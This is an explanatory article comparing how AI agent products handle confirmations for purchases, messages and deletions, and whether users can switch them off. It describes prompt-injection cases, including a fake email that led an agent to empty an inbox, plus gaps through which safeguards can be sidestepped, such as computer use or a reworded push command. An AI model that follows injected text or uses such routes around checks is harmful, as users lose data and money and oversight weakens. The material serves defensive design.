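# Confirmations that users cannot switch off for purchases, messages and deletions by AI agents

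## What is a confirmation that the user cannot switch off?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking, typing or running commands, rather than only answering. Agent products usually ask the user for permission at certain points, and many let the user choose how often. Some keep a stop in place even when the user has chosen to be asked as little as possible. Before paying for something, sending a message or deleting data, the agent still halts, or it does not take the step at all. The simplest stop of this kind is a confirmation that the user cannot switch off, in which the agent describes a single action it is about to take and waits for a yes or a no, whatever the user chose earlier.

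An agent's mistake can have more serious consequences than a chatbot's, because a user can ignore a recommendation for the wrong hotel, but an agent can book it. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's models, describes how such an agent works. The model receives a picture of the screen and returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The developer's software performs the action and sends back a new picture, and this repeats until the model requests no further action. The available actions are general ones such as clicking, scrolling, typing and dragging, with no separate action for buying or deleting. A click that opens the next photo of a room is therefore the same kind of action as a click that pays for the room, so a company that wants its agent to stop before the payment needs some way to tell from context what the click will do.

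Browser agents operate websites. Some work in the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in to email, shops and a bank. Others use a browser on a remote computer. The one described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* has its own cookies and sign-ins, and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. When a remote agent needs an answer, it pauses until the user comes back, so a question that takes a second to answer can hold up the task for hours.

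An approval mode is a setting with which the user decides how often the agent must ask before acting. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for example, describes three modes for a browser agent that runs as an extension. In "Manually approve", the agent pauses before each action and the user allows or denies it. In "Automatically approve", it checks each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe and asks only when needed. In "Skip all approvals", formerly called "Act without asking", it does not pause and nothing checks its actions automatically. A product's maximum autonomy is the mode in which its agent asks least, so one company's maximum may well be more cautious than another's middle setting.

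The stops guard against prompt injection as well as user error. Prompt injection is text that someone places in a web page, email or file to make an agent follow a person other than its user. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a user asks for a restaurant for a group dinner, and the agent comes across a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile site. In a test described in eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, a fake email told Anthropic's agent to delete all messages "for security reasons", and it emptied the inbox without asking. A confirmation gives the user a chance to catch such an action even when the attack has already fooled the agent. This works only if the hostile text cannot give the approval, which is why OpenAI now tells developers that nothing written in a page, document or tool result can grant permission.

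### Four treatments of a risky step

Suppose a user sets an agent to maximum autonomy and asks it to book a prepaid hotel room for a group trip, email the other guests, and delete the old travel files. The hotel may not refund the money, nobody can reliably recall an email sent under the user's name, and the files may be gone for good. For its first browser agent, Operator, OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo that harm. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, lists financial transactions, sent emails and deleted calendar events among the actions that called for safeguards, so all three parts of the hotel task would have qualified.

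A **confirmation** is a question the agent asks before it completes an action. When booking a hotel, for example, the agent chooses a room and fills in the form, then states the hotel, dates and price, and books only if the user says yes. It also asks before sending an email it has drafted or deleting files it has selected. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation in this way. In one OpenAI example, the agent says it has selected every email under a certain Gmail label and is about to delete them, then asks whether to proceed.

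OpenAI advises developers to have the agent do all the safe work first and ask immediately before the risky action, because the user has little to judge at the start of a task. The question should explain the action and its risk. An agent may group several actions into one question if they are imminent and well defined. In the example, once the form is complete and the email is drafted, the user might answer once for both. The question should not include later steps that are still unclear.

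In a **takeover**, the user performs the step. The agent opens the hotel's payment page in the browser and hands over control; the user types the card number, presses the buy button and hands control back. This takes more effort than a confirmation, which the user can give by typing "yes" on a phone. It also lets the user keep the card number from the agent, which a confirmation does not. For the email and the files, the user would press "send" and "delete" by hand, which takes little effort but leaves little of the errand automated. OpenAI recommends that developers require a takeover in only a few cases, such as the last step of changing a password or getting past a browser's security warning.

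**Prohibition.** A prohibited action is one that the product will not perform even if the user allows it. Anthropic prohibits purchases and permanent deletions in its Chrome extension, so the agent could find the room but not book it, and the user would have to delete the old files. Prohibition can be hard to distinguish from takeover in practice, because the user presses the button in both cases. But a takeover is a planned step in the task, after which the agent carries on.

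**Pre-approval** is permission that the user gives before the task or in the first instruction, and it replaces a later confirmation. The user in the example explicitly asked for the room, the email and the deletion. If the product counts that request as permission, the agent does all three without pausing.

A company can accept pre-approval for some actions and not others. OpenAI tells developers that a clear initial instruction is enough for signing in to a site that the user asked to visit, and for uploading, moving or renaming files. For financial transactions, sending anything to a third party in the user's name, and deleting data, the agent should ask at the moment of action even if the user has already given a clear instruction. Under these rules, an agent told to move old travel files into an archive folder would do so without asking, but it would ask before deleting them. The main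 reason for this difference seems to be that moving files is easier to reverse.

A single product can mix these treatments. For example, it might have the user take over to enter a card number, ask for confirmation before the agent sends an email, and prohibit the agent from emptying the trash.

### What makes a stop non-waivable

A protection is non-waivable if the person it protects cannot give it up by agreement or by changing a setting. One way to check for such protections in an agent is to set it to maximum autonomy, give it the hotel task and see where it still stops for confirmation.

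By definition, users cannot switch off prohibitions. They can switch off confirmations and takeovers in some products but not in others, so the word "confirmation" alone does not show whether a step is optional. Pre-approval makes this harder to check because it is another way to skip these steps. If no setting removes a confirmation but a sentence in the user's first instruction can replace it, the user can still waive it. A confirmation is fully non-waivable only if neither a setting nor an instruction can remove it.

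The name of a setting is a poor guide to which confirmations it switches off. Anthropic describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which the agent does not pause to ask, but it requires explicit permission for a few steps, such as granting authorisations, in every mode. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the choices "Always ask", "Auto approve" and "Always allow" look like approval modes but control only which websites the agent may open. OpenAI says that users still need to review important actions on a site they have allowed, so a user who picks "Always allow" has not asked for unreviewed payments.

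Other confirmations are plainly optional. OpenAI let ChatGPT send texts through Apple's Messages app in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT release notes* say the user approves each message and its recipients "by default".

It also matters whether the product lets users choose how autonomous the agent is. Operator's users could leave standing instructions, such as which airlines to prefer, but OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced no setting that would remove the confirmations. The first pilot of Anthropic's Chrome extension did have an autonomous mode, but according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*, the protections for sensitive actions stayed on in that mode too. Both designs prevent the agent from buying a hotel room without asking, but only users who chose the pilot's autonomous mode had said they would rather not be asked. The complaint that a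 company is overriding its customer's choice is much stronger in their case, and this is mainly the kind of confirmation that needs a justification.

"Non-waivable" means only that the user cannot switch the confirmation off. A developer who builds an agent on OpenAI's models can ignore the advice about confirmations, and a company can remove a confirmation from its own product in the next update.

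Lawyers make a similar distinction between default and mandatory rules. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule, such as one giving consumers certain rights to cancel a purchase, applies whatever they agree. The approval before a text message resembles a default rule. A confirmation that remains even at maximum autonomy resembles a mandatory rule, although it comes from a company's design decision rather than a statute.

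### Operator and its successors

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. It used its own browser and read pages from screenshots. OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to screen out bots), and it did not collect or screenshot what the user typed during a takeover. It was supposed to ask the user before taking a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. It declined some tasks outright, including banking transactions and decisions on job applications. OpenAI said that Operator also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email, which paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode falls outside the four treatments because it requires the user to be present throughout, not to answer a question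 about a particular action.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's control of websites with the company's research tool and added a command line and connections to apps such as Gmail. According to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI kept the confirmation before purchases, the takeover for logins and the watch mode for sending email, and trained the new agent to refuse bank transfers. It also rated the overall risk as higher than Operator's, because the agent had more tools and more people would use it.

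ChatGPT agent was no longer available by August 2026, and OpenAI was directing its users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks released on 9 July. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber complained that Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login, because it had no way to hand the browser over to the user. At the time, OpenAI was telling users, in an earlier edition of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, to keep to public websites that required neither sign-in nor payment. Work could have searched for the hotel room in the example, but the product did not support paying for it.

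On 25 August OpenAI extended Work's browser to some websites that require a login. The user enters the password in a secure form hidden from the model. Payments became possible at the same time, and OpenAI kept the earlier safeguard that Work would always ask before completing a reservation or a payment.

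## Which browser agents and assistants still stop at maximum autonomy?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish rules on what their consumer agents do before spending a user's money. ChatGPT Work and Microsoft's Copilot Tasks ask for consent, Claude in Chrome refuses, and Google's browser agent may hand the payment over to the user. The rules for messages and deletions vary more. Anthropic's Chrome extension has no fixed stop before sending messages, and Anthropic relaxed its rule on deletions in autumn 2026. These are the companies' own descriptions of how their products should behave, and an agent can fail to follow them.

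### What the settings change

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser has three settings for when the user must approve a new site. Under "Always ask", the default, the user reviews each request to open a new site. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT checks the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets it open any site, which OpenAI advises against. Users can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting.

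None of the three affects payments. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page still treats access to a site and approval of an important action as separate permissions. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, published the day after signed-in browsing arrived in August, drew the same distinction. OpenAI describes no setting that removes the confirmations themselves.

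In Claude in Chrome, the modes do govern actions, and "Skip all approvals" is the most autonomous. Anthropic's permissions guide says this mode has no pauses and no automatic checks, which seems at first to conflict with the rest of the guide. The November 2026 edition also contains two lists of limits that apply in every mode.

The first list contains actions that need the user's explicit permission:

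- modifying permission settings
- granting authorisations
- entering potentially sensitive information into websites
- permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash or deleting emails, files or messages

The second contains prohibited actions. Claude may not make purchases or other financial transactions, create accounts, handle sensitive card or identity data, download files from untrusted sources, give investment advice, execute trades, modify system files, or follow instructions it finds in emails or web pages.

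In that description, "checks" probably means only the automated safety review in "Automatically approve", which would mean that Skip mode drops that review but keeps the two lists. But a user who reads only the description of Skip would expect no questions, and would be surprised when the agent asked about emptying the trash.

When a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. The list of confirmations that apply in every mode includes the last two but not downloads, so a user in Skip mode cannot count on being asked before a download.

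Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work such as sorting files and preparing reports, has the same three modes and a second set of controls underneath them. It reaches outside services through connectors, for example to the user's email account, and each connector contains tools, such as one that sends a message. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the user can give each tool one of four settings:

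| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs unchecked, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless an automated check flags the action | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |

"Always ask" is unusual because it still applies at maximum autonomy if the user has chosen it. It is not mandatory, since the user can switch it off by selecting "Always allow" for the tool during a chat. It lets someone require approval for sending email without having to approve every other step.

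According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, an organisation can decide whether its members may skip approval for connector tools that write data. If it doesn't let them, members cannot waive the confirmation, but the organisation still can.

Skip mode may also be in the process of being removed for some users. Anthropic is rolling out a version of Claude that merges ordinary chat with Cowork, and the permission setting in its message box offers only Auto and Manual. Auto, the more autonomous of the two, includes an automated check.

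Google has no comparable scale of autonomy. Auto browse, the agent built into Gemini in Chrome, has an on-off switch, and users can withdraw its permission to sign in to particular sites. Each task begins with a plan that the user reviews before pressing "Start Task". Gemini Spark, Google's more general assistant, can work through auto browse or a browser on a remote computer, and it asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing the web. Each product has only one mode, which includes these stops, so users cannot opt out of them.

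### Purchases

OpenAI's treatment of payments changed within two months. In July 2026, the cloud browser supported neither sign-in nor payment. A task that reached either step stopped, and OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to return the page for the user to review. The user could not allow the task to continue, so in practice payments were prohibited.

The July edition nevertheless had a general rule that ChatGPT was to ask before any action that might be difficult to undo or that would create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. The current edition has almost the same rule, but adds "making a payment" as an example and states that the question will appear in the chat. When OpenAI made payments possible in August, the July rule in effect already required a confirmation for them.

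Users still have to complete some purchases themselves. OpenAI warns that they may have to take over if a website doesn't support the transaction or ChatGPT restricts it. Taking over does not always work. The MacStories reviewer could not get signed-in browsing to work at all in Safari on a Mac, and sometimes the interface froze or the login panel never appeared after the agent had asked for help. The reviewer had better results on an iPhone.

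Anthropic, by contrast, tightened its rule on purchases. When it launched the pilot of its Chrome extension in August 2025, the agent had to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, which the company listed as "publishing, purchasing, or sharing personal data" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*). A year later purchases were on the prohibited list, where they remain.

Other Anthropic pages are less consistent with this ban. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* has a separate list of prohibited activities that includes stock trading and getting past CAPTCHAs but not ordinary shopping. The page also holds users responsible for actions Claude performs on their behalf, including "purchases or financial transactions". This may be a precaution in case the ban fails, or standard text for several products, since the same item appears in *Use Claude Cowork safely*. A user who read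 only the Chrome safety page could reasonably conclude that the extension can buy things.

In Cowork, the safeguards on a purchase depend on how the agent makes it. Browser tasks run in Claude in Chrome or in a browser inside the Claude desktop app, and Anthropic says in *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* that both have the same safeguards. The ban should therefore apply to purchases on websites. A connector that could place orders would instead follow the settings in the table above, and in Skip mode a tool set to "Needs approval" runs without confirmation. Beyond that, Anthropic only advises users not to schedule tasks that make purchases, and to switch to Manual when a mistake would be hard to undo.

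Google prefers to hand the task back to the user. When auto browse launched in January 2026, Parisa Tabriz, Google's vice president for Chrome, wrote in *The new era of browsing* that the agent would pause for tasks such as making a purchase and either ask for confirmation or prompt the user to complete them. An accompanying picture showed a booking on the travel site Expedia with a "Take over task" button. Google's undated help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, says only that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. The same page warns that Gemini could mistakenly complete a purchase without the user's permission.

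According to the October 2026 edition of Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google has designed Spark to ask for confirmation of certain actions, including purchases. Spark may also pause so that the user can type in payment details.

In May 2026, before Spark's release, Android Authority reported on an onboarding screen with a blunter warning from Google that Spark might buy things without asking in some situations.

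Microsoft's Copilot Tasks, an agent that works in the background with its own computer and browser, also asks for consent before "meaningful actions like spending money or sending a message", according to the company's early 2026 announcement, *Copilot Tasks*. Microsoft suggests using it to monitor hotel rates and rebook automatically when the price drops. But a rebooking normally commits the user's money, so the agent would presumably find the cheaper room by itself and then wait for approval before rebooking. The announcement is also weaker evidence than a permissions guide, because it shows that Microsoft designed the agent to ask but not whether a setting or an earlier instruction can remove the question.

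### Messages

Claude in Chrome is least restrictive about emailing the other guests. The guide lists sending a message neither among the actions that need explicit permission nor among the prohibited ones. As the guide is written, an agent in Skip mode can write the email and send it under the user's name without pausing. It would have to stop if the email required it to type sensitive information into the page, or if the site was one where Claude requires approval for every action. An ordinary note about arrival times would probably meet neither condition.

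The 2025 pilot had "publishing" on its list of actions to confirm, which makes it look stricter, although publishing a post is different from emailing four friends. The list also described the agent's ordinary behaviour. For the experimental autonomous mode, Anthropic promised only "certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions", as quoted in *From Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a set of notes on the announcement. It did not specify there whether publishing was one of those actions. Anthropic has since dropped publishing from its list of confirmations, but users may always have been able to switch that confirmation off.

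In its permissions guide, Anthropic advises users of Auto mode to stay close, or to consider Manual, for work that involves money, "messages sent as you" or important files. In Cowork, it suggests the "Always ask" setting for a tool that sends email. Both rely on the user to anticipate the danger. Anthropic is still introducing "Always ask" gradually. The setting covers only the chosen tool, and Claude may be able to reach the same information through another one. If nobody answers, a scheduled task may finish without using the tool.

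OpenAI's general rule for the cloud browser does not mention messages. The rule might still cover them, since a message is hard to take back. But OpenAI also suggests using the browser to request quotes from businesses, which means sending something to a stranger on the user's behalf, and it is unclear whether every such request counts as a commitment.

The rule for ChatGPT's desktop browser is clearer. Some websites now offer "site tools", functions that an agent can call to search a catalogue or update a shopping cart, for instance, without clicking through the page. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists the actions that require confirmation: sharing personal information, making purchases, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages for the user. It adds that site tools follow the same confirmation requirements as other browser tasks. If those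 tasks include ones in the cloud browser, the email to the guests also requires confirmation there.

On that page, OpenAI also rules out pre-approval in one case, the sharing of sensitive information. ChatGPT must explain what it will send, where and why, and ask immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. If a user began with "send the hotel my passport number", ChatGPT would still ask before sending it. This is close to a confirmation that users cannot waive at all, because neither a setting nor an earlier instruction removes it.

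Google's Auto browse "aims to ask" before sending communications, submitting a web form or scheduling an event. The last two include many of the less obvious ways of contacting someone. Google's confirmation rule for Spark also covers messages and forms.

Microsoft has used two different methods. In Copilot Cowork, its agent for office tasks, the user sees a preview of what the agent plans to do and a button that names the action, such as "Send" or "Post". Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* advises users to check the recipients and the content before pressing it. For Actions in the Edge browser, Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes a prompt that depends on the kind of site: the agent stops and asks permission to continue when the context appears sensitive, as with email, banking or health. This prompt could come before the agent has written anything,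 so a user who lets it into the mailbox may not have seen the message it will send.

### Deletions

Anthropic no longer prohibits its Chrome agent from deleting things permanently. In late August 2026, Anthropic's prohibited list included both permanent deletions and purchases. By November, the company had moved permanent deletions, with the same examples, to the list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode. It had also removed "permanently deleting files" from a sentence elsewhere in the guide about what Claude cannot do. The other entries on both lists did not change.

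This relaxes the rule by letting users approve deletions, but no mode removes the confirmation. Even in Skip mode, the user has to approve the deletion. Anthropic's guide gives no reason for the change. Usefulness is a plausible motive, because clearing out an inbox is a common chore, and an agent that may select two thousand old newsletters but not delete them saves little work.

Cowork's deletion protection requires the user to select "Allow" in a prompt before Claude permanently deletes any files. However, Anthropic says on its safety page that this happens "by default" and that the protection does not cover computer use, in which Claude operates the mouse and keyboard of the user's own machine. Claude needs permission to use each application, but through an approved one it can open, change or delete files, including files outside the folders the user has connected. Claude may therefore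 need confirmation to delete a file with Cowork's file tools, but not to drag the same file to the bin and empty the bin on screen.

Connectors leave a similar gap. In Auto mode, a tool that its connector marks as destructive triggers an extra check or a question to the user, even if the user has set it to "Always allow". Anthropic lists no such exception for Skip mode. The deletion protection covers files, whereas the Chrome guide explicitly includes emails and messages. Under the published rules, an agent in Skip mode would have to ask before deleting an email on a web page but might not have to before deleting it through a connector.

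Google's rules cover "modifying your data", which should include deletion. Spark can delete files in Google Drive and cancel calendar events, and Google has designed it to ask before changing data. Google makes an explicit exception for private entries in Google Tasks, its to-do list, where Spark can perform bulk actions without confirmation. Edits to shared documents require the user to review and confirm the planned changes. The difference makes some sense because a mistake in a shared document affects other people, though losing a long private to-do list can be just as painful.

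ChatGPT handles deletions much as it handles messages. OpenAI's list for the desktop browser includes deleting data, and in the cloud browser a permanent deletion falls under the rule for actions that could be hard to reverse.

### May ask, aims to ask, will ask

Google describes its safeguards in weaker terms than Anthropic does. Google says Gemini "may ask" the user to take over and "aims to ask" for confirmation, whereas Anthropic "requires" explicit permission and "prohibits" purchases. OpenAI uses both weaker and stronger wording within two sentences, saying first that it has designed ChatGPT to request confirmation and then that ChatGPT "will ask".

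Google describes no setting that lets the user turn off the question before Gemini sends an email, but its weak wording implies that the agent may fail to ask when it should. Google warns that Gemini may order something without permission, and may also ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. The company calls the user's own monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for unexpected purchases.

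Google promises without qualification that the agent "asks for your permission" before it uses a login saved in Google Password Manager. The password manager hides the password from Gemini, so this stop may depend less on the agent's judgement of what it is about to do.

Anthropic's firm wording is not evidence that Claude asks more reliably than Gemini, and its safety pages carry the same kind of warning that safeguards can fail. The wording matters more for what users can hold the company to. If Claude in Chrome books the wrong hotel room, the user can point to a flat prohibition, while a user of auto browse was told that this might happen.

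The table shows how each product is documented to handle each action in its least restrictive mode. It includes any qualifications that companies attach to their promises.

| Product and date of the rules | Purchase | Message | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser (November 2026) | Confirmation; payments were impossible in July | Confirmation if hard to reverse or a real-world commitment | Confirmation, as an action that could be hard to reverse |
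| ChatGPT desktop app, built-in browser (undated) | Confirmation | Confirmation | Confirmation |
| Claude in Chrome, Skip mode (November 2026) | Prohibited | No fixed stop | Confirmation; prohibited in August |
| Claude Cowork, Skip mode (November 2026) | Prohibited in its browsers; connector tools follow the user's settings | Through a connector, confirmation only if the user has set the tool to "Always ask" | Confirmation for files, but not under computer use |
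| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse (undated) | "May ask" for takeover | "Aims to ask" for confirmation | "Aims to ask" for confirmation before modifying data |
| Gemini Spark (October 2026) | "Designed to ask" for confirmation; possible takeover for payment details | "Designed to ask" for confirmation | "Designed to ask" before modifying data; none for bulk actions on private Google Tasks |
| Microsoft Copilot Tasks (early 2026) | "Designed to ask" for consent | "Designed to ask" for consent | Not among the examples in Microsoft's consent rule |

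## What makes an agent stop, and can that be turned off?

A company that publishes a rule requiring its agent to ask before paying also needs a way to enforce it. It can train the model to ask, have a second model review each action the first proposes, or write a fixed rule into the software that carries out the actions. Most products combine these methods. They fail in different ways, and different people can remove them.

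### Trained, reviewed and rule-based stops

Suppose the agent in the hotel example has filled in the booking form, and only the button that pays is left.

If the stop comes from training, the model has to detect from the screenshot that the next click would, for example, spend money, and then output a question to the user instead of the click. OpenAI trained Operator to do this. If the model misreads the page, or if hostile text leads it to act as if the user has already agreed, it outputs the click, and in the simplest design nothing else blocks it. Only the vendor can undo the training, but developers and users can still influence the behaviour through their instructions, to an extent that is hard to predict.

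When an agent has a reviewing model, the software holds the click that the first model returns and sends a description of it to the reviewer, which approves or rejects it. Designers can keep the web page from the reviewer so that an attacker can't address it directly, but the reviewer can still misjudge the click. Some products let the user choose a mode without the reviewer, and a developer can build an agent without one. Otherwise, only the vendor can remove it.

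A fixed rule is program code that compares each action with a list, such as one of websites, commands or tools. If the action matches, the software stops, whatever the model has concluded. Nothing on a web page can change that, but the rule catches only what its author wrote down. A rule can match a command to delete a folder because the command names the folder, but a click is given as screen coordinates, which don't show that it will make a payment. This is probably why companies write fixed rules about websites and deletion commands and leave most purchases to a model's judgement. The vendor decides whether a fixed rule can be turned off, and by whom.

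Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic explains that instructions shape what the model tries to do, but the surrounding software enforces the permission rules, and instructions don't change what the software allows. These rules can be literal. According to the same documentation, a rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command when an option is inserted between the two words.

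### OpenAI's three levels of confirmation

OpenAI publishes a detailed list of risky actions for developers who build agents on its models. OpenAI sorts them into three levels:

| Level | What should happen | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off required | The user performs the step | The final step of changing a password; getting past a safety barrier such as a browser's security warning or a paywall |
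| Always confirm at action time | The agent asks immediately before the step | Confirming financial transactions; sending, posting or submitting anything on the user's behalf; deleting local or cloud data; changing account permissions; installing or running new downloads; solving CAPTCHAs; changing notification subscriptions or system settings; medical-care actions |
| Pre-approval can be enough | The agent proceeds if the first instruction explicitly allowed the step | Signing in to a site the user asked to visit; accepting browser permission prompts and other parties' "are you sure?" warnings; passing age verification; uploading, moving or renaming files; entering model-written code into tools; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

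Purchases, messages and deletions are all in the middle row, so an agent should still ask the user about each of them, even when the first instruction was clear. Under the bottom row, an agent may click through a hotel site's own "are you sure?" box based on the first instruction, but it should ask the user about the payment that the box confirms.

OpenAI advises asking for confirmation at the point of risk. When an agent is booking a hotel, this lets the user judge an actual room, price and cancellation policy, and spares them from approving a purchase that never happens because the hotel is full.

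OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, so the agent has to ask before it types a passport number rather than before it presses "submit". This makes sense because a website can read a form field while someone is still filling it in. Opening a web address that contains the data also counts as transmission.

Developers have to write these stops themselves, because the model only requests an action and the developer's program performs it. OpenAI says that the model's request to act is not the user's permission, and that instructions to the model complement such controls but don't replace them. If the model returns several actions at once, the program has to stop before the first one that needs confirmation. If the user declines, the program has to tell the model which actions ran and which did not.

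This is harder when the model writes code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the screen, instead of returning clicks one at a time. A single program could fill in the form, press the payment button and email the guests before anyone saw a new screenshot. OpenAI suggests putting the permission checks into the functions that the program calls, so that the payment function itself pauses. Its sample software takes a cruder approach, asking the user to approve every program before it runs. OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and warns that a developer who removes the approval step still has to supply the specific rules. Showing code to most hotel guests would be a poor way to ask for confirmation.

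OpenAI also offers passages that developers can adapt for the model's instructions, and one of them is less strict than the table. It tells the agent to confirm before posting, sending or uploading data anywhere that changes who can access it, unless the user has "already given narrow, specific consent in the initial prompt". An email to the other guests falls under both this passage, which concerns data, and the table's middle row, which concerns speaking for the user. If a developer pasted in only this passage, the agent could send the email without asking for confirmation, provided the user had named the recipients and the content at the start. ChatGPT's own desktop browser does not accept advance consent for sharing sensitive information.

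A developer can therefore leave out almost any of these confirmations. Any habit of asking that OpenAI trained into the model remains, but the user cannot tell from the outside whether a question comes from that training or from the developer's code.

### Chrome's layers

Shortly before launching auto browse, Google described a design that uses all three mechanisms. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the planning model, which reads web pages and decides what to do next, is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google trains this model on known attacks and uses techniques that make it favour the user's instructions over the text of a page. Google built the rest of the design on the assumption that these defences will sometimes fail.

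Each time the planning model proposes an action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks only whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot feed it text directly. If the action fails the check, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

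The critic is a good defence against the hostile comment that tells an agent to fetch a password reset code, because the code is unrelated to the user's request to find a restaurant. It is less useful when the agent picks the wrong weekend for a hotel booking. Paying for the room serves the user's goal, so the critic may well approve the payment, and the user would still need a confirmation to catch the wrong dates.

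Another layer limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that never sees untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. The full design keeps one set of sites that the agent may read and another on which it may also click and type. A malicious hotel review could not easily make the agent type into the user's email account, because the email site would not be in the second set. Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites on which the agent could act. Chrome also has a fixed check that restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since an invented address could carry private data to an attacker.

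Chrome's confirmations are in addition to these layers and have three triggers. The agent needs the user's approval before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those with banking or medical information, which Chrome identifies by checking a fixed list. It also needs approval before signing in with Google Password Manager. Before payments, messages and other consequential actions, it "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or have the user complete the step.

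The fixed list should be the more dependable of these, because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. But it responds only to the site, so an agent just reading a bank balance triggers it, while one about to pay on an ordinary hotel's website presumably does not. For the hotel payment, Chrome has to recognise that a payment is about to happen. Parker compares this step with Google's other safety classifiers and writes that the team is still improving its accuracy on edge cases and grey areas. That helps to explain why Google's help pages say only that Gemini "may ask".

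Parker mentions no setting that lets users turn off the critic, the site list or the confirmations. Google can change all three through Chrome's automatic updates, which Parker presents as an advantage because fixes reach users quickly.

### The classifier in Claude's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers responded by skipping permission checks altogether. Anthropic offered auto mode as an alternative, and by late November 2026 it was the default for new interactive sessions.

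According to Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode checks each proposed action in a fixed order. The user's own rules come first and can allow an action, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask the user. Read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder mostly go ahead. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second model that approves or blocks the action.

When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions, but not what the agent found in files or on web pages. The reasoning is the same as for Chrome's critic, though Anthropic gives its classifier much more of the conversation. A separate check scans incoming content for suspicious text before the agent reads it.

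By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks messages containing sensitive details that the user did not authorise for the recipient, so it should block an email that gives one guest another guest's passport number. The published list of default blocks does not mention purchases, which is understandable in a tool for programmers.

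A block differs from a confirmation because the agent continues without waiting for the user to decide. Claude receives the reason for the block and carries on with the task, while the user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list afterwards. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the reviewing service gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

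The user can also clear some blocks in conversation, but Anthropic interprets such permission narrowly. The message has to name both the action and what specifically makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" does not clear the block, because a force push overwrites a shared version of the code and the user has not said which one. Permission normally covers one action, and some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. Prohibiting an action is easier, since "don't push" is enough to forbid pushing until a later message allows it. However, the classifier re-reads the conversation each time, so the ban can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

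Users can leave auto mode at any time, so the classifier is optional for them. An employer can prevent its staff from using auto mode, and Anthropic can turn the mode off from its servers.

### What bypassPermissions skips

Claude Code's most autonomous mode is called bypassPermissions. The September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists "Everything" as what runs in this mode without asking. The mode has no classifier and almost no prompts. The agent can write to "protected paths", which include a project's version history and the agent's own configuration files.

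Anthropic warns that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection and says to use it only in isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access. Users have to accept responsibility in a dialog the first time they start an interactive session in it. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with full administrator rights, except inside a recognised sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach). Employers can block the mode.

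Other coding agents have had similar modes. In OpenAI's 2025 documentation for Codex, one setting controlled what the agent's commands could reach and another controlled when it had to ask for permission. "Full access" removed both restrictions. Google's Gemini CLI had a mode that approved every action automatically, but turning it on also turned on a sandbox by default. Anthropic also separates what an agent can reach from when it must ask, and expects people who turn off the permission prompts to limit what the agent can reach.

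Despite the word "Everything", the September page also lists actions that no mode approves automatically:

- tools for which the user has written a rule that requires a question
- tools in a connected service for which the user's organisation requires approval
- tools that need the user's involvement by design
- commands that would delete a "critical path"
- certain messages between the user's own Claude sessions
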